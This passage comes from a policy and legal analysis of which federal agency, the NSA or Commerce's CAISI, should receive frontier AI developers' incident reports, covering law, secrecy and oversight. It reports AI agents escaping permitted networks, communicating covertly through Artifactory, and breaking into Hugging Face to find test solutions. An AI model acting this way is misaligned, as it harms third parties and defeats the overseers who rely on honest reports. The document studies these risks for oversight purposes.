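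It is also hard to judge what the NSA's work with AI companies has achieved. Before the AI Security Center existed, an NSA study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to SecurityWeek. On its current web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center promises "Threat Driven Insights" but gives no number of companies warned, break-ins prevented or vulnerabilities fixed. NSA (2026) lists two news items under "Frontier Models": the advisory, dated September 8, and a June statement in which the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged swift action on AI.

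The public record of the NSA's success in protecting companies is thin, so anyone who argues that Congress should give it the reports because of that success will have trouble finding a number to support the argument. The thin record doesn't show that the NSA has done little, since the agency doesn't want the spies it has stopped to learn how it caught them.

### From an attempted login to a warning

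Item (d) of the hypothetical report is the best example of something an intelligence agency could use. An unknown party tried to log in to the server that holds the company's training code. Suppose the company tells the NSA the same day. The details below are invented, but they show what the company and the NSA would each contribute.

1. The company sends the time of the attempt, the network address it came from, the account name that the party used and any traces of its software.
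2. The company checks what its escaped agent, the one in item (c), was doing at that moment. If the agent's logs record the login attempt, the search for a spy can stop.
3. The logs rule the agent out, so NSA analysts look for the address in the intelligence they have collected abroad. They find that a foreign intelligence service rented a server at that address two weeks earlier.
4. The analysts consider whether this is a coincidence. Criminals and spies often rent from the same providers, and an address can change hands in a day. But the account name belongs to an engineer whose personal email the same service broke into last year, which makes a coincidence much less likely.
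5. They ask whether any other AI developer has seen the address. One has, and had dismissed it as routine scanning.
6. The NSA writes a warning that leaves out how it knows. It tells both companies to block a list of addresses, reset the engineer's passwords and search for a particular file.
7. The first company finds the file on a laptop, and the FBI opens an investigation.

The case for an intelligence agency is strong on this item, though a civilian agency could help with much of it. CAISI could ask sensible questions about the escaped agent, and CISA could ask other companies about the address. But neither could have completed steps 3 and 4 without access to foreign intelligence, and the company would probably have recorded the attempt as another failed login by an unknown party.

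Acting on the warning still takes several organizations. The NSA can't arrest anybody, so it needs the FBI for an investigation in the United States, and only the company can change its own passwords. President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, should help build the necessary contacts. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), it tells the FBI, the DNI's office and the national cyber director to form "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. But the stated purpose is to get the newest models to national security staff faster, and it is unclear whether a worried security engineer would think to call officials who built a relationship in order to buy models.

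The example also depends on speed. Spies change servers often. If the company had saved the login attempt for a quarterly report, the address could have reached the NSA three months late, when someone unrelated might be using it. Even if the NSA is the right agency to have this kind of information, an immediate notice about the one event would be a much better way to deliver it than a periodic report.

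The NSA needed to know about the escaped agent so that nobody mistook the agent for a spy, but it hardly used the rest of the report and had no need to know what share of research tasks the company's AI had led.

### Why the share of research led by AI needs different expertise

Item (a), the rise in AI-led research tasks from 5% to 40% in six months, might reflect a change in how tasks were counted, even though it looks alarming. Suppose the company logged 100 tasks in the first month and AI led five of them. If staff later logged the same five pieces of work as 63 smaller tasks and the other 95 as before, AI would lead 63 of 158 tasks, or 40%, even though the research had not changed.

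An official would need to ask how large the tasks were, who classified them, and whether the classification had changed. If the rise was real, the official would then need to find out what the humans still did. A researcher who reads AI-designed experiments carefully and rejects a third of them is providing a check, but one who approves forty in a morning probably isn't. To tell the difference, the official would have to look at the experiments and be able to recognize a bad one.

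Foreign intelligence can't answer any of that. No intercepted message from Beijing will reveal how an American company counts its tasks.

The NSA has people who understand machine learning, and on its page about the center it claims decades of experience in the field. Some of them could surely learn to read these reports. But using AI to analyze signals, or protecting it from hackers, is different from running research at a leading developer. CAISI's staff don't necessarily have experience running such research either, since they mostly test models. Fist and colleagues would address this by letting CAISI place staff inside the companies, where they could see the major research projects and how models are used internally.

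Intelligence does help officials judge what the 40% means for the competition with China. If Chinese companies had automated a similar share of their research, an American company might be reluctant to slow down and add more human review. Fist and colleagues want the NSA, CIA and FBI to set up a joint organization that would collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies, including their executives, lead researchers and computer systems. It could send its findings to whichever agency had the American reports, so it wouldn't need to receive those reports itself. However, its analysts could more easily spot what mattered if they knew roughly what American companies had achieved.

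Item (b), the unreleased model that is far ahead of the public one, calls for both kinds of expertise. An AI researcher would ask what the model is better at and whether the gap comes from a new method or just more computing power. A counterintelligence officer would ask who knows about the model and where the company keeps the weights, and could do that job with only a rough idea of the model's value.

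### The Hugging Face intrusion

Item (c) involves an agent that left its permitted network, and a real case from July 2026 shows how such an agent can look from the outside. According to Fortune (2026), an intruder attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, from July 9 to July 13. It took about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. That is about one action every 25 seconds if it worked nonstop for five days.

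Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring first detected the attack, and the company reported it to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When Hugging Face went public on July 16, it knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but not whose. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had been taking a test of their hacking skills and had broken into Hugging Face to look for the solutions.

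Hugging Face doesn't seem to have blamed a foreign government. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the time that the agent was so sophisticated that it appeared to come from a frontier lab, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026). He guessed correctly, but someone else could easily have guessed a foreign state, because the models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, as skilled state hackers do.

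The use of an AI agent wouldn't have ruled out a foreign state's involvement either. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee the month before, Meserole (2026) said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used advanced agents in their cyber operations, from scouting targets to removing data.

Early notice from OpenAI might have prevented such a mistake. This is an inference, and nobody involved appears to have argued it publicly. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists two earlier events on the company's own systems. In May its agents used Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages, in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July they compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. If OpenAI had told the government about the outage and its cause when it happened, an official who read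 Hugging Face's complaint would have had an obvious company to call, and the five days might have been cut to an afternoon.

OpenAI couldn't have reported that its agents had caused the outage until it had worked that out. The official would also have needed both OpenAI's notice and Hugging Face's complaint. If one had gone to the NSA and the other to the police, neither office would have had both.

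CISA, the FBI or CAISI could have made the match without secret intelligence, using only the two documents and a phone. The NSA could have added that it saw no sign of a foreign service behind the attack. That would have been only slightly reassuring, because the NSA doesn't see everything foreign services do.

Early notice could also cause the opposite mistake. Officials who know that a developer's agents have escaped before may blame the agents for an intrusion by a foreign service. A foreign service that learned of the escape might try to make its own work look like the agents'. To avoid this mistake, somebody would have to check each suspicious action against the developer's logs, and the reliability of that check would depend on the quality of the logs.

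The Hugging Face case is good evidence that escaped agents should be reported promptly to an office that also hears from the victims of attacks, but much weaker evidence that this office should be the NSA.

### Could the warnings flow only one way?

The agencies already warn companies without receiving reports on their research. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced that the administration would share intelligence with AI companies about distillation campaigns, including the tactics involved. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists other parts of his plan, such as helping the companies coordinate their defenses. None of these depends on the companies telling the government how they use AI in their research.

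The September advisory fits that approach. As summarized in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), it tells companies to look for accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits, and suggests quietly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model. Any company can follow this advice without giving the NSA anything in return.

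Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, also have an agreement to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Many developers have voluntary channels to the government, including to CAISI. Meserole, who directs the Forum, advised Congress to strengthen these channels rather than create new ones, and warned that important signals could get lost if the channels carried too much information. An industry group has an obvious interest in keeping information sharing voluntary, but he may be right about the volume, since an analyst looking for spies would have little use for 200 pages on research productivity.

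A serious weakness of one-way warnings is that an agency may not recognize a threat to something it has never heard of. For example, the NSA might intercept a message in which a foreign officer asks a contact for "the Heron files". If Heron is the internal name of an AI company's unreleased model, the message is an emergency. But if nobody has told the NSA what Heron is, the message may sit in a database with thousands of others.

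This is probably the best argument for sending an intelligence agency something regularly, but it supports sending a short list of sensitive project names, the places where the company keeps the weights and code, the addresses its systems use, and perhaps the people with the most access. The company could update the list whenever a project began or ended. An internal research report built on Fist and colleagues' five categories would omit most of this information, and most of its contents wouldn't help anyone recognize the message about Heron.

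After warning a company, the agency also needs to know whether the company found the file, so that it can improve the next warning or abandon a false lead. The company can tell the agency by replying to that warning. Again, this requires a working relationship, not a full account of the research.

### A store of reports would itself be a target

Spies would badly want the reports held by any agency that collected them from all the leading developers. Unlike someone who broke into a single company, a thief with the whole collection could compare the companies, see which was furthest ahead, and target the one with the weakest safeguards. Government systems aren't always secure. The Cipher Brief mentions that Chinese hackers have breached the State Department.

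The damage would depend on the contents. A foreign service would learn little from item (a) if the company had already published the figure, as Anthropic has done with its own. It would learn from item (b) where to look. Item (d) would be the worst to lose, because the intruder would learn that the company had noticed the login attempt and how much it had worked out.

This objection doesn't clearly favor a civilian recipient. The NSA has classified networks, cleared staff and long practice at keeping secrets, and Commerce would have to spend money to reach the same standard for its most sensitive reports. The NSA has also lost a great many secrets to insiders, most famously to Edward Snowden, a contractor who took a large collection of its files in 2013. It is already one of the world's most attractive targets for foreign services, and the reports would give them another reason to try. (Keeping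 the reports secret would have costs for public accountability as well.)

The risk of theft is a reason to collect less information in one place, since a government can't lose a company's server addresses if it doesn't hold them. But a spy would also want to steal the short list that would help the NSA recognize a reference to "the Heron files", so the agency best placed to use that list would need to protect it unusually well.

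### The Institute for Progress's division of labor

Fist and colleagues take most of the counterintelligence case seriously, but they still want Commerce and CAISI to lead and the NSA, CIA and FBI to protect the companies from foreign spies. They want the White House to define the intelligence agencies' role in a classified memorandum.

They chose Commerce mostly for its expertise. CAISI would be in the same department as the government's leading semiconductor experts, the officials who run export controls, and analysts who follow the AI industry. Those people could help judge whether a company's progress came from better ideas or more chips. CAISI would also advise the agencies responsible for particular dangers, including the NSA on cybersecurity.

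Fist and colleagues also want the NSA to tell CAISI how productive AI has been in the NSA's code-breaking work, so that CAISI can understand what models can do in practice. This suggestion is unusual, since most discussions of the two agencies assume that CAISI will give information to the NSA.

Fist and colleagues want CAISI and the NSA to write security guidelines for protecting model weights. They also want CAISI, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and federally funded research centers to build a small, highly secure computing facility. RAND estimates that a basic version would cost $37 million to $50 million and a larger one $277 million to $345 million. The facility could hold a company's weights if the threat became serious enough, and it could be a safer place to test models that might try to escape. The NSA's knowledge of how states break into computers would be very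 useful there, and the agency could contribute it without reading any research reports.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, reached a similar position. It recommended CAISI, rather than a security agency, as the lead agency on AI risks, even though it argued that private companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage AI's risks to the country. It also recommended a separate working group, led by the White House's science office and the National Security Council, to coordinate on national security.

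Under the Institute for Progress's plan, a company that found the login attempt in item (d) in its server logs would have two government contacts and would need to know which to call. It could phone the FBI or NSA immediately and leave the rise in AI-led research for its report to Commerce. The case is harder if the company doesn't recognize the attempt as the work of a spy and mentions it only deep in that report. Someone at CAISI would then have to notice it and have a contact at the NSA who would take the call.

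## What does the law allow these agencies to collect from American companies?

No law gives the NSA a general power to demand a research report from an American AI company. If a company sends one voluntarily, the NSA can usually accept it, though it may have to delete parts later. The executive branch wrote most of the rules on what the NSA can do with the report, and it can change them without asking Congress.

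The main text is the White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which President Reagan signed and President George W. Bush amended in 2008. It sets out what each intelligence agency does and lets the agencies collect, keep or pass on information about "United States persons" only under procedures the attorney general has approved. For the NSA, those procedures are in a 2016 Defense Department manual, which the NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) reproduces with adjustments for its own staff.

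### When a company counts as a US person

The order's definition of a US person includes any corporation incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic qualify. Under the manual, a subsidiary incorporated abroad does not qualify, even if an American company owns all of it. An American developer that ran part of its research through a British subsidiary would therefore have weaker protection for that part.

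The people named in a report have their own legal status, separate from the company's. Citizens and known permanent residents are US persons, but a researcher on a temporary work visa is not. The NSA has to presume that anyone in the United States is a US person unless it has specific information that they aren't. Item (d) of the hypothetical report might name the engineer whose account the unknown party tried to use. The company can consent to the NSA having information about itself, but it isn't clear that it can consent for the engineer.

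### What consent permits

Under the manual, the NSA may deliberately collect information about US persons, including companies, if it reasonably believes that it needs the information for an authorized intelligence mission and if the information falls into one of 13 categories. One category is consent, which can be oral, or implied if the agency gave adequate notice. The agency's own lawyers decide whether the notice was adequate.

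So a company's consent satisfies only the second test. Item (d), the attempted login, would easily pass the first as well, because catching foreign spies is one of the NSA's missions. Item (a), the rise in AI-led research tasks from 5% to 40%, is harder to justify under the first test. The manual defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organizations and people, or international terrorists, which doesn't cover how an American company divides its work between humans and AI. The NSA could reply that it needs an American baseline to judge how far Chinese companies have got. That argument is reasonable, but there appears to be no public ruling on it.

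Regular reports make the problem worse. Under the manual, information is collected when the NSA receives it, even if the company volunteered it. If someone repeatedly volunteers information about US persons that is irrelevant to the NSA's missions, the agency must "take appropriate steps to address such collection." Quarterly reports full of productivity figures might fit that description, and the NSA might have to ask the company to leave the figures out.

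The manual governs only foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. When the defense secretary gives the NSA some other mission, the agency follows the rules for Defense Department offices that don't do intelligence. The AI Security Center belongs to the NSA's cybersecurity side, so a government lawyer could argue that accepting a report there isn't intelligence collection. That argument would remove the difficulty about item (a), but it could also remove the manual's limits on keeping and sharing the report. A company would therefore want to know which side of the NSA would receive its report.

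If a company refused to report, the NSA couldn't lawfully wiretap it to find out about its research. Under the manual, electronic surveillance of a target in the United States generally requires approval from the attorney general or a special court, and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Keeping its research secret doesn't make an American developer either of these. The manual also bars the NSA from conducting physical searches.

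### What the CIA and NSA have no power to do

The CIA faces the clearest restriction. The U.S. Code gives its director "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions." Congress used almost the same words when it created the agency in 1947. The *Legal Analysis* of the Rockefeller Commission, a presidential panel that investigated the CIA's domestic activities in 1975, concluded that everything the agency does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence.

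The CIA can't subpoena an internal research report. It is less clear whether the agency could regularly receive reports that companies volunteered. Reading a company's account of a foreign break-in is ordinary counterintelligence, but a CIA office that reviewed every developer's incidents and told the developers what to fix would look much more like an internal security function.

This ban names the CIA and not the NSA, but the NSA lacks the power even without a ban. As the Rockefeller Commission noted, a federal agency has only the authority that the Constitution or a statute gives it. Executive Order 12333 assigns the NSA signals intelligence, support for military operations, and the role of National Manager for National Security Systems, but not the regulation of private companies.

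National security systems are, roughly, the government's classified, military and intelligence computer systems, including those that contractors run for it. If an AI company operates a model on a classified network for the Defense Department, the NSA has some authority over how the company secures that system. The cluster where the company trains its next model doesn't become a national security system just because the government is a customer.

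Executive Order 14409 comes closest to an exception, because the NSA director decides which models are covered frontier models. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of the assessment, and quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, as saying the label "isn't voluntary at all."

Koopman is right that the order lets the NSA classify a model without the developer's agreement, but that power does not require the developer to answer questions. He also says that a company can decline to give access, and without it the NSA will have trouble testing a model that has never been released outside the company.

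The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the CIA's restriction to the DNI. If the bill became law, Clayton could still ask companies for incident reports as chairman of the Super Intelligence Force, but any power to require those reports would need another source.

### Three ways a report could arrive

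| Route | Who could compel an answer? | What penalty could follow? | What would Congress have to write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary submission | Nobody | None for silence, but possible prosecution for a deliberate lie | Nothing, unless it wanted to limit how agencies use the report |
| Duty in a defense contract | The contracting agency, under the terms of the contract | Withheld payment, termination, a ban on future contracts, or damages for false claims | Nothing, unless it wanted the same duty in every contract |
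| New statute | The agency that the statute names, probably with help from the courts | Whatever the statute provides | The duty, the recipient, the penalty and the limits on use |

A company that reports voluntarily takes on some legal risk. Knowingly lying to an agency about something material is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and a company with no duty to report can avoid that risk by saying nothing. The company also can't rely on Executive Order 14409 to protect its secrets, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

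A contract can be much stricter, but it binds companies only while they sell to the government. A contract for a chatbot on a classified network wouldn't normally cover the developer's research on its next model. Officials would have to negotiate a clause to cover it, and the developer could refuse and lose the sale. Defense contractors already report some cyber incidents under similar clauses.

The manual lets the NSA pass information to "any person or entity" if the US person concerned has consented. A sales team that agreed to a broad consent clause to close a deal could therefore waive most of the company's protection under the manual.

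Only a statute could reach every developer. Congress would have to decide which companies must report, how often, what the reports must cover, and whether the recipient can ask follow-up questions. If the recipient were the NSA, Congress would also have to give it a new job, overseeing domestic research. The agency would need either subpoena power or a way for the attorney general to enforce its questions in court. If the recipient were the CIA, Congress would have to make an exception to a rule in place since 1947. Giving the reports to the Commerce Department, as the FRONTIER Act would, would avoid both problems.

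The president might instead try to claim the power under an existing law, as Biden did with the Defense Production Act for the 2024 demand. Trump rescinded that order, apparently before any court had ruled on whether this use of the Act was lawful.

A civilian agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions normally has to publish them for comment and get approval from the White House budget office. But the manual exempts information that the Defense Department collects during intelligence activities. Outsiders would therefore probably see Commerce's form before any company filled it in, and they might never see the NSA's.

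### Who else could read the report?

Once the NSA has a report, it can share it fairly widely. For most government recipients, the manual requires only a reasonable belief that the recipient needs the information for its lawful work. The NSA can share even more easily with other intelligence agencies, because it can send them information so they can check whether it is relevant to them.

Prosecution is a serious concern for a company with an item like (c), the agent that left its permitted network. Executive Order 12333 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to report possible violations of certain federal criminal laws to the attorney general, including violations by outsiders. A separate agreement between the Defense and Justice Departments specifies which crimes count. An unintended escape may not be a crime, since the main computer-intrusion offenses require intent. But the company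 wouldn't decide whether to refer the matter, and neither the order nor the manual contains a promise that prosecutors won't use a voluntary report against the company that sent it.

The rules on sharing information for procurement are looser inside the Defense Department than outside it. The NSA's director or a delegate has to approve sending information about a US person to a civilian agency for any purpose other than intelligence, security, law enforcement or a few similar ones. Buying software isn't one of those purposes, so the NSA would need that approval to share with a civilian procurement office, but not to share within the Defense Department. On this reading, a Pentagon official negotiating a price with an AI company could see item (b), the company's unreleased model, as long as the NSA reasonably believed that the official needed it for the job.

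The manual treats defense contractors as part of the department for this purpose, and some of them compete with the company that wrote the report. The Trade Secrets Act would help protect the company by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authorization. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation counts as authorization only if it rests on power that Congress granted. A company could argue that an internal manual doesn't meet that standard. The government could answer that the Act wasn't meant to stop two of its own offices from sharing a document. The company's argument is much stronger when the report is disclosed to a competitor than when it is shared between government offices.

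The NSA can also share reports with foreign governments if it reasonably believes that the recipient needs the information for its lawful work, and if the NSA's director or a delegate finds that sharing is consistent with international agreements and American disclosure policy. The company cannot veto the sharing. For example, the NSA could tell Britain's signals agency about a dangerous model if that agency needed to know, and in an emergency most people would probably want it to.

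Under the manual, the NSA should leave out details that identify a US person where practicable and if the message makes sense without them. This protects the company's identity but not its secrets. A memo stating that "one leading American developer" has reached 40% would comply, though there are so few leading developers that many readers could guess which one.

The NSA must also evaluate volunteered information about US persons promptly and delete what it can't justify keeping, normally within five years. Its director can extend that limit by up to five years. If a company consented to the collection and the NSA reasonably believes it needs the information for an intelligence mission, the agency can keep it permanently. AI changes so quickly that a report would lose most of its commercial value before the NSA had to delete it.

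A company that thought the NSA had broken these rules would have difficulty enforcing them, because both the order and the manual state that they create no rights enforceable in court. The company could complain to the agency's inspector general or to Congress. The Justice Department can approve exceptions to the manual, and the NSA director can make one without that approval when a threat to national security leaves no time to get it.

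### Would a civilian recipient keep the report away from the intelligence agencies?

Executive Order 12333 requires the heads of all departments, including Commerce, to give the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) access to information "relevant to the national security," unless a law, the president, or the attorney general acting for the president has excluded it. The Super Intelligence Force has already called incident disclosure a national security obligation, so the DNI's lawyers are unlikely to read that phrase narrowly.

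So a statute that named Commerce as the only recipient could still leave the reports open to the DNI. To prevent that, Congress would have to explicitly exclude the reports from the DNI's access or list the purposes for which Commerce may share them. The bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee described in August would help a little, because it would narrow the National Security Act's definition of national intelligence to foreign threats. The DNI would then have a weaker claim to item (a) but much the same claim to item (d). But the bill would also set up an intelligence community counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department, which would put intelligence staff closer to the reports.

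The manual also allows for the opposite arrangement, in which the NSA stores the reports but doesn't read them. Information the NSA maintains for another part of the government doesn't count as collected if it has no access to that information for intelligence purposes. Commerce could therefore keep its most sensitive reports on the NSA's secure systems, and an NSA analyst who wanted to see one would have to ask Commerce.

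## What happens to public accountability when the recipient works in secret?

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical report sends its four items to either CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, or the NSA. In either case, outsiders would probably read little of the report, because companies keep much of this information private and the law lets both agencies protect it. The choice of agency has more effect on whether anyone can find out that the report exists, who can check what the agency did about it, and how much those people may say afterwards.

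### Who could read the report?

At Commerce, the report would at first be commercially confidential but not classified. CAISI's staff could read it without a security clearance, though the Trade Secrets Act would bar them from leaking the company's secrets. They could presumably show parts of it to an outside expert who had signed a nondisclosure agreement, for example to check how the company counted the tasks in item (a).

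A report sent to Commerce could still be classified. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, which still appears to be in force, officials may classify information that the government controls if it concerns one of several listed subjects and they can describe how its release would damage national security. The subjects include intelligence activities, technology related to national security, and the vulnerabilities of important systems. The commerce secretary can classify information up to the level of Secret. Item (b), the unreleased model's lead over the public one, might well qualify at either agency. But an official would struggle to describe the damage from releasing item (a), the rise in AI-led research tasks, now that Anthropic has published a similar rise.

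The NSA works under the same order, and a company's report doesn't become secret just because the NSA receives it. But the NSA's own analysis and replies would be secret much more often. In the example of the attempted login, anyone who learned that NSA analysts had traced the address to a foreign service could work out something about how the agency collects intelligence. Once an analyst writes that finding next to item (d), the NSA has to protect the combined document and probably its follow-up questions.

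Classifying the government's copy doesn't ordinarily stop a company from publishing its own figures. The company would have much less freedom to share the NSA's replies. The engineers who best understand item (c), the agent that left its permitted network, may have no clearance, and those who aren't American citizens normally can't get one. The NSA could ask them unclassified questions but might be unable to tell them why.

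### What would a request for the report produce?

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Three of its nine exemptions matter most here. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

If a reporter asked Commerce for the report, Commerce would have to look for it, delete the exempt parts and release whatever it could reasonably separate from them. Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, would remove a lot. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, such information has counted as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government promised to keep it private too. Item (b) meets that test, and so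 does item (a) unless the company has already published the figure. The reporter would have a better argument for the release of item (c), because an account of an AI agent's escape isn't obviously commercial. Commerce would delete the engineer's name from item (d) on privacy grounds and probably find a reason to delete most of the technical details.

She might wait a year for a few heavily redacted pages, but she would still know that the company had filed a report, when it was filed and roughly how long it was. She could sue, and Commerce would have to defend its redactions to a judge. For most exemptions, it would also have to show that it could foresee some harm from release. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act or another bill with a confidentiality clause, Commerce might be able to rely on Exemption 3 and give her even less.

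The NSA has its own secrecy statute. Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959 provides that no law requires disclosure of the agency's organization, functions or any information about its activities.

In January 2010, Google suffered a cyberattack that mainly targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Newspapers reported that the company had contacted the NSA immediately afterwards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked the NSA for its communications with Google about security. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *EPIC v NSA Order*, the NSA acknowledged that it worked with many commercial partners but refused to confirm or deny that Google was one. Lawyers call this a Glomar response.

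EPIC lost in the trial court and again on appeal. Writing for the appeals court in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, Brown (2012) held that any relationship or communication between the NSA and a private company is an activity that section 6 protects. The protection applied no matter who made contact first, so it covered even an unsolicited letter from Google. The NSA did not have to search for the documents, release the harmless parts or show that disclosure would do harm. The news reports and a former NSA director's public comments didn't weaken its position, because only an official acknowledgement from the agency counts.

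EPIC had also argued that the NSA's work on protecting computer systems deserved less secrecy than its spying. Brown rejected the distinction because the statute doesn't make it. So the rules on collection and sharing might depend on which side of the NSA received a company's report, but the public would face the same secrecy from both. In a note on the case for a legal audience, *DC Circuit FOIA Ruling Extends Unique Non-Disclosure Rights of Intelligence Agencies*, Overman, Greenspahn and Robbins (2012) treated these non-disclosure rights as ones that other agencies don't have.

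If our reporter asked the NSA for the hypothetical report, the agency could reply with a short letter that didn't reveal whether the company had ever reported anything. It could probably do so even if the company had published the figure from item (a) on its website. This is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme, because the public would want to know above all whether companies were still taking part. If a developer stopped reporting in March, the NSA would give the same answer in April as in February.

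If a new statute publicly required every large developer to report each quarter, the NSA would have trouble arguing that a report's existence was secret, though section 6 could still protect its contents. The NSA can also release information when it wants to, as it did in its September advisory on Chinese distillation, but the reporter couldn't force it to.

Brown also gave a practical reason for the secrecy. Companies might hesitate to contact the NSA if they knew that the contact could become public. Clayton, the DNI, similarly wants talks between companies and the government to be "candid and comprehensive", MeriTalk reported. The argument is convincing for a company that has just found an intruder and doesn't yet know what the intruder took. It's weaker for productivity figures that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish voluntarily.

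If a company sent the same account to Commerce and the NSA, the reporter could ask Commerce for its copy. This could already happen with item (c), since the October guide on AI incidents asks companies to notify both the NIST center and the NSA center. Commerce would have to search for the document but would probably consult the NSA before releasing anything.

### What could Congress and the auditors see?

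Three committees mainly oversee the Commerce Department's AI work: Senate Commerce, House Science, and House Energy and Commerce. Their members could ask to see a confidential report, and normally question officials in public. The NSA answers to the House and Senate intelligence committees and, as part of the Defense Department, to the armed services committees.

Defenders of secret oversight can point out that the law requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, which is a stronger general duty than Commerce owes the committees that oversee it. On paper, Congress might therefore learn more about a report if the NSA held it than if Commerce did, provided that the NSA's lawyers regarded receiving it as an intelligence activity.

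Members of Congress who learn something in secret can do less with it than if it were public. The intelligence committees have roughly forty members between them, out of 535 in Congress, and they do most of their work behind closed doors. In March 2013, at a rare public hearing, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said that it did not, or "not wittingly." Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, as his committee had known for years, but he couldn't say so in public. There was no real public debate until three months later, when Edward Snowden broke the law by leaking the program's existence. Congress ended the program in 2015.

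Congress can also question an agency when it requests money. CAISI's budget is public, but the details of the NSA's are classified. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations. Legislators therefore have one less opportunity to ask what the new work costs and who is doing it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could examine how CAISI had handled the reports and go to court if Commerce withheld the records. It can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 DNI directive generally requires the intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO but excludes most intelligence collection, analysis and counterintelligence from GAO's reviews. GAO would therefore have little chance of seeing what the NSA did about item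 (d), the attempted login. It would have a better claim to see what the NSA did about item (a), unless the government described that work as intelligence too.

Each agency also has an inspector general, who investigates waste, abuse and retaliation. The president appoints the NSA's inspector general, with Senate confirmation. That office has staff with security clearances and access to secret files, and it publishes unclassified versions of some of its findings. The defense secretary can cite national security to stop the Defense Department's separate inspector general from investigating intelligence matters, but must explain the decision to Congress. The commerce secretary has no such power. Neither agency's inspector general is safe from political pressure, since Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one night in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

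All of these overseers examine the agency rather than the company. GAO could discover that CAISI had left item (c) unread for five months, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether the company's account of the escape was true. An overseer would need help from someone inside the company to do that.

### Where could an employee raise a concern?

An engineer who saw three agents escape could tell that item (c) is misleading if the report mentions only one. But she may never learn of the omission, since few of her colleagues will have read a confidential report. This would be a problem whichever agency received the report.

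If she did find out, her legal protection would be uneven. AIWI (2026), an organization that works on protections for people inside AI companies, describes it as a patchwork of state laws and laws written for other industries. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. A federal trade-secrets law protects people who confidentially tell officials about suspected lawbreaking, but her company might have underestimated the danger without breaking any law.

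The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of that gap. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* explains that the bill would cover warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health and safety or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. The bill is also meant to deal with the restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements that departing employees sign. Senator Grassley's office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that such agreements discourage people from talking to the federal government, including Congress.

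Grassley introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee and was still there in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that the bill left out some contract evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI laws. Leaving out evaluators could matter a great deal if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their promises to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, because those evaluators would be well placed to notice a third escaped agent.

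A supporter quoted by Senator Coons's office (2025) said the bill would ensure that legitimate national security concerns "reach regulators" in time. The NSA isn't a regulator, and a law that made it the primary recipient should specify whether a worried engineer could safely call it. The engineer would also need a contact there. A civilian office could publish a phone number and explain how it handles complaints. The NSA could do the same, but it might have to stop explaining once a complaint involved a foreign intelligence service.

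Government employees could also raise the alarm. Suppose an official reads about the escaped agent and sees that her superiors are ignoring it. If she worked at CAISI, the Whistleblower Protection Act would cover her. She could go to an inspector general or to Congress, and if her superiors punished her, she could take her case to an independent board. She could even talk to a reporter if the information wasn't classified and no statute forbade its release, although the Trade Secrets Act would limit what she could say about the company.

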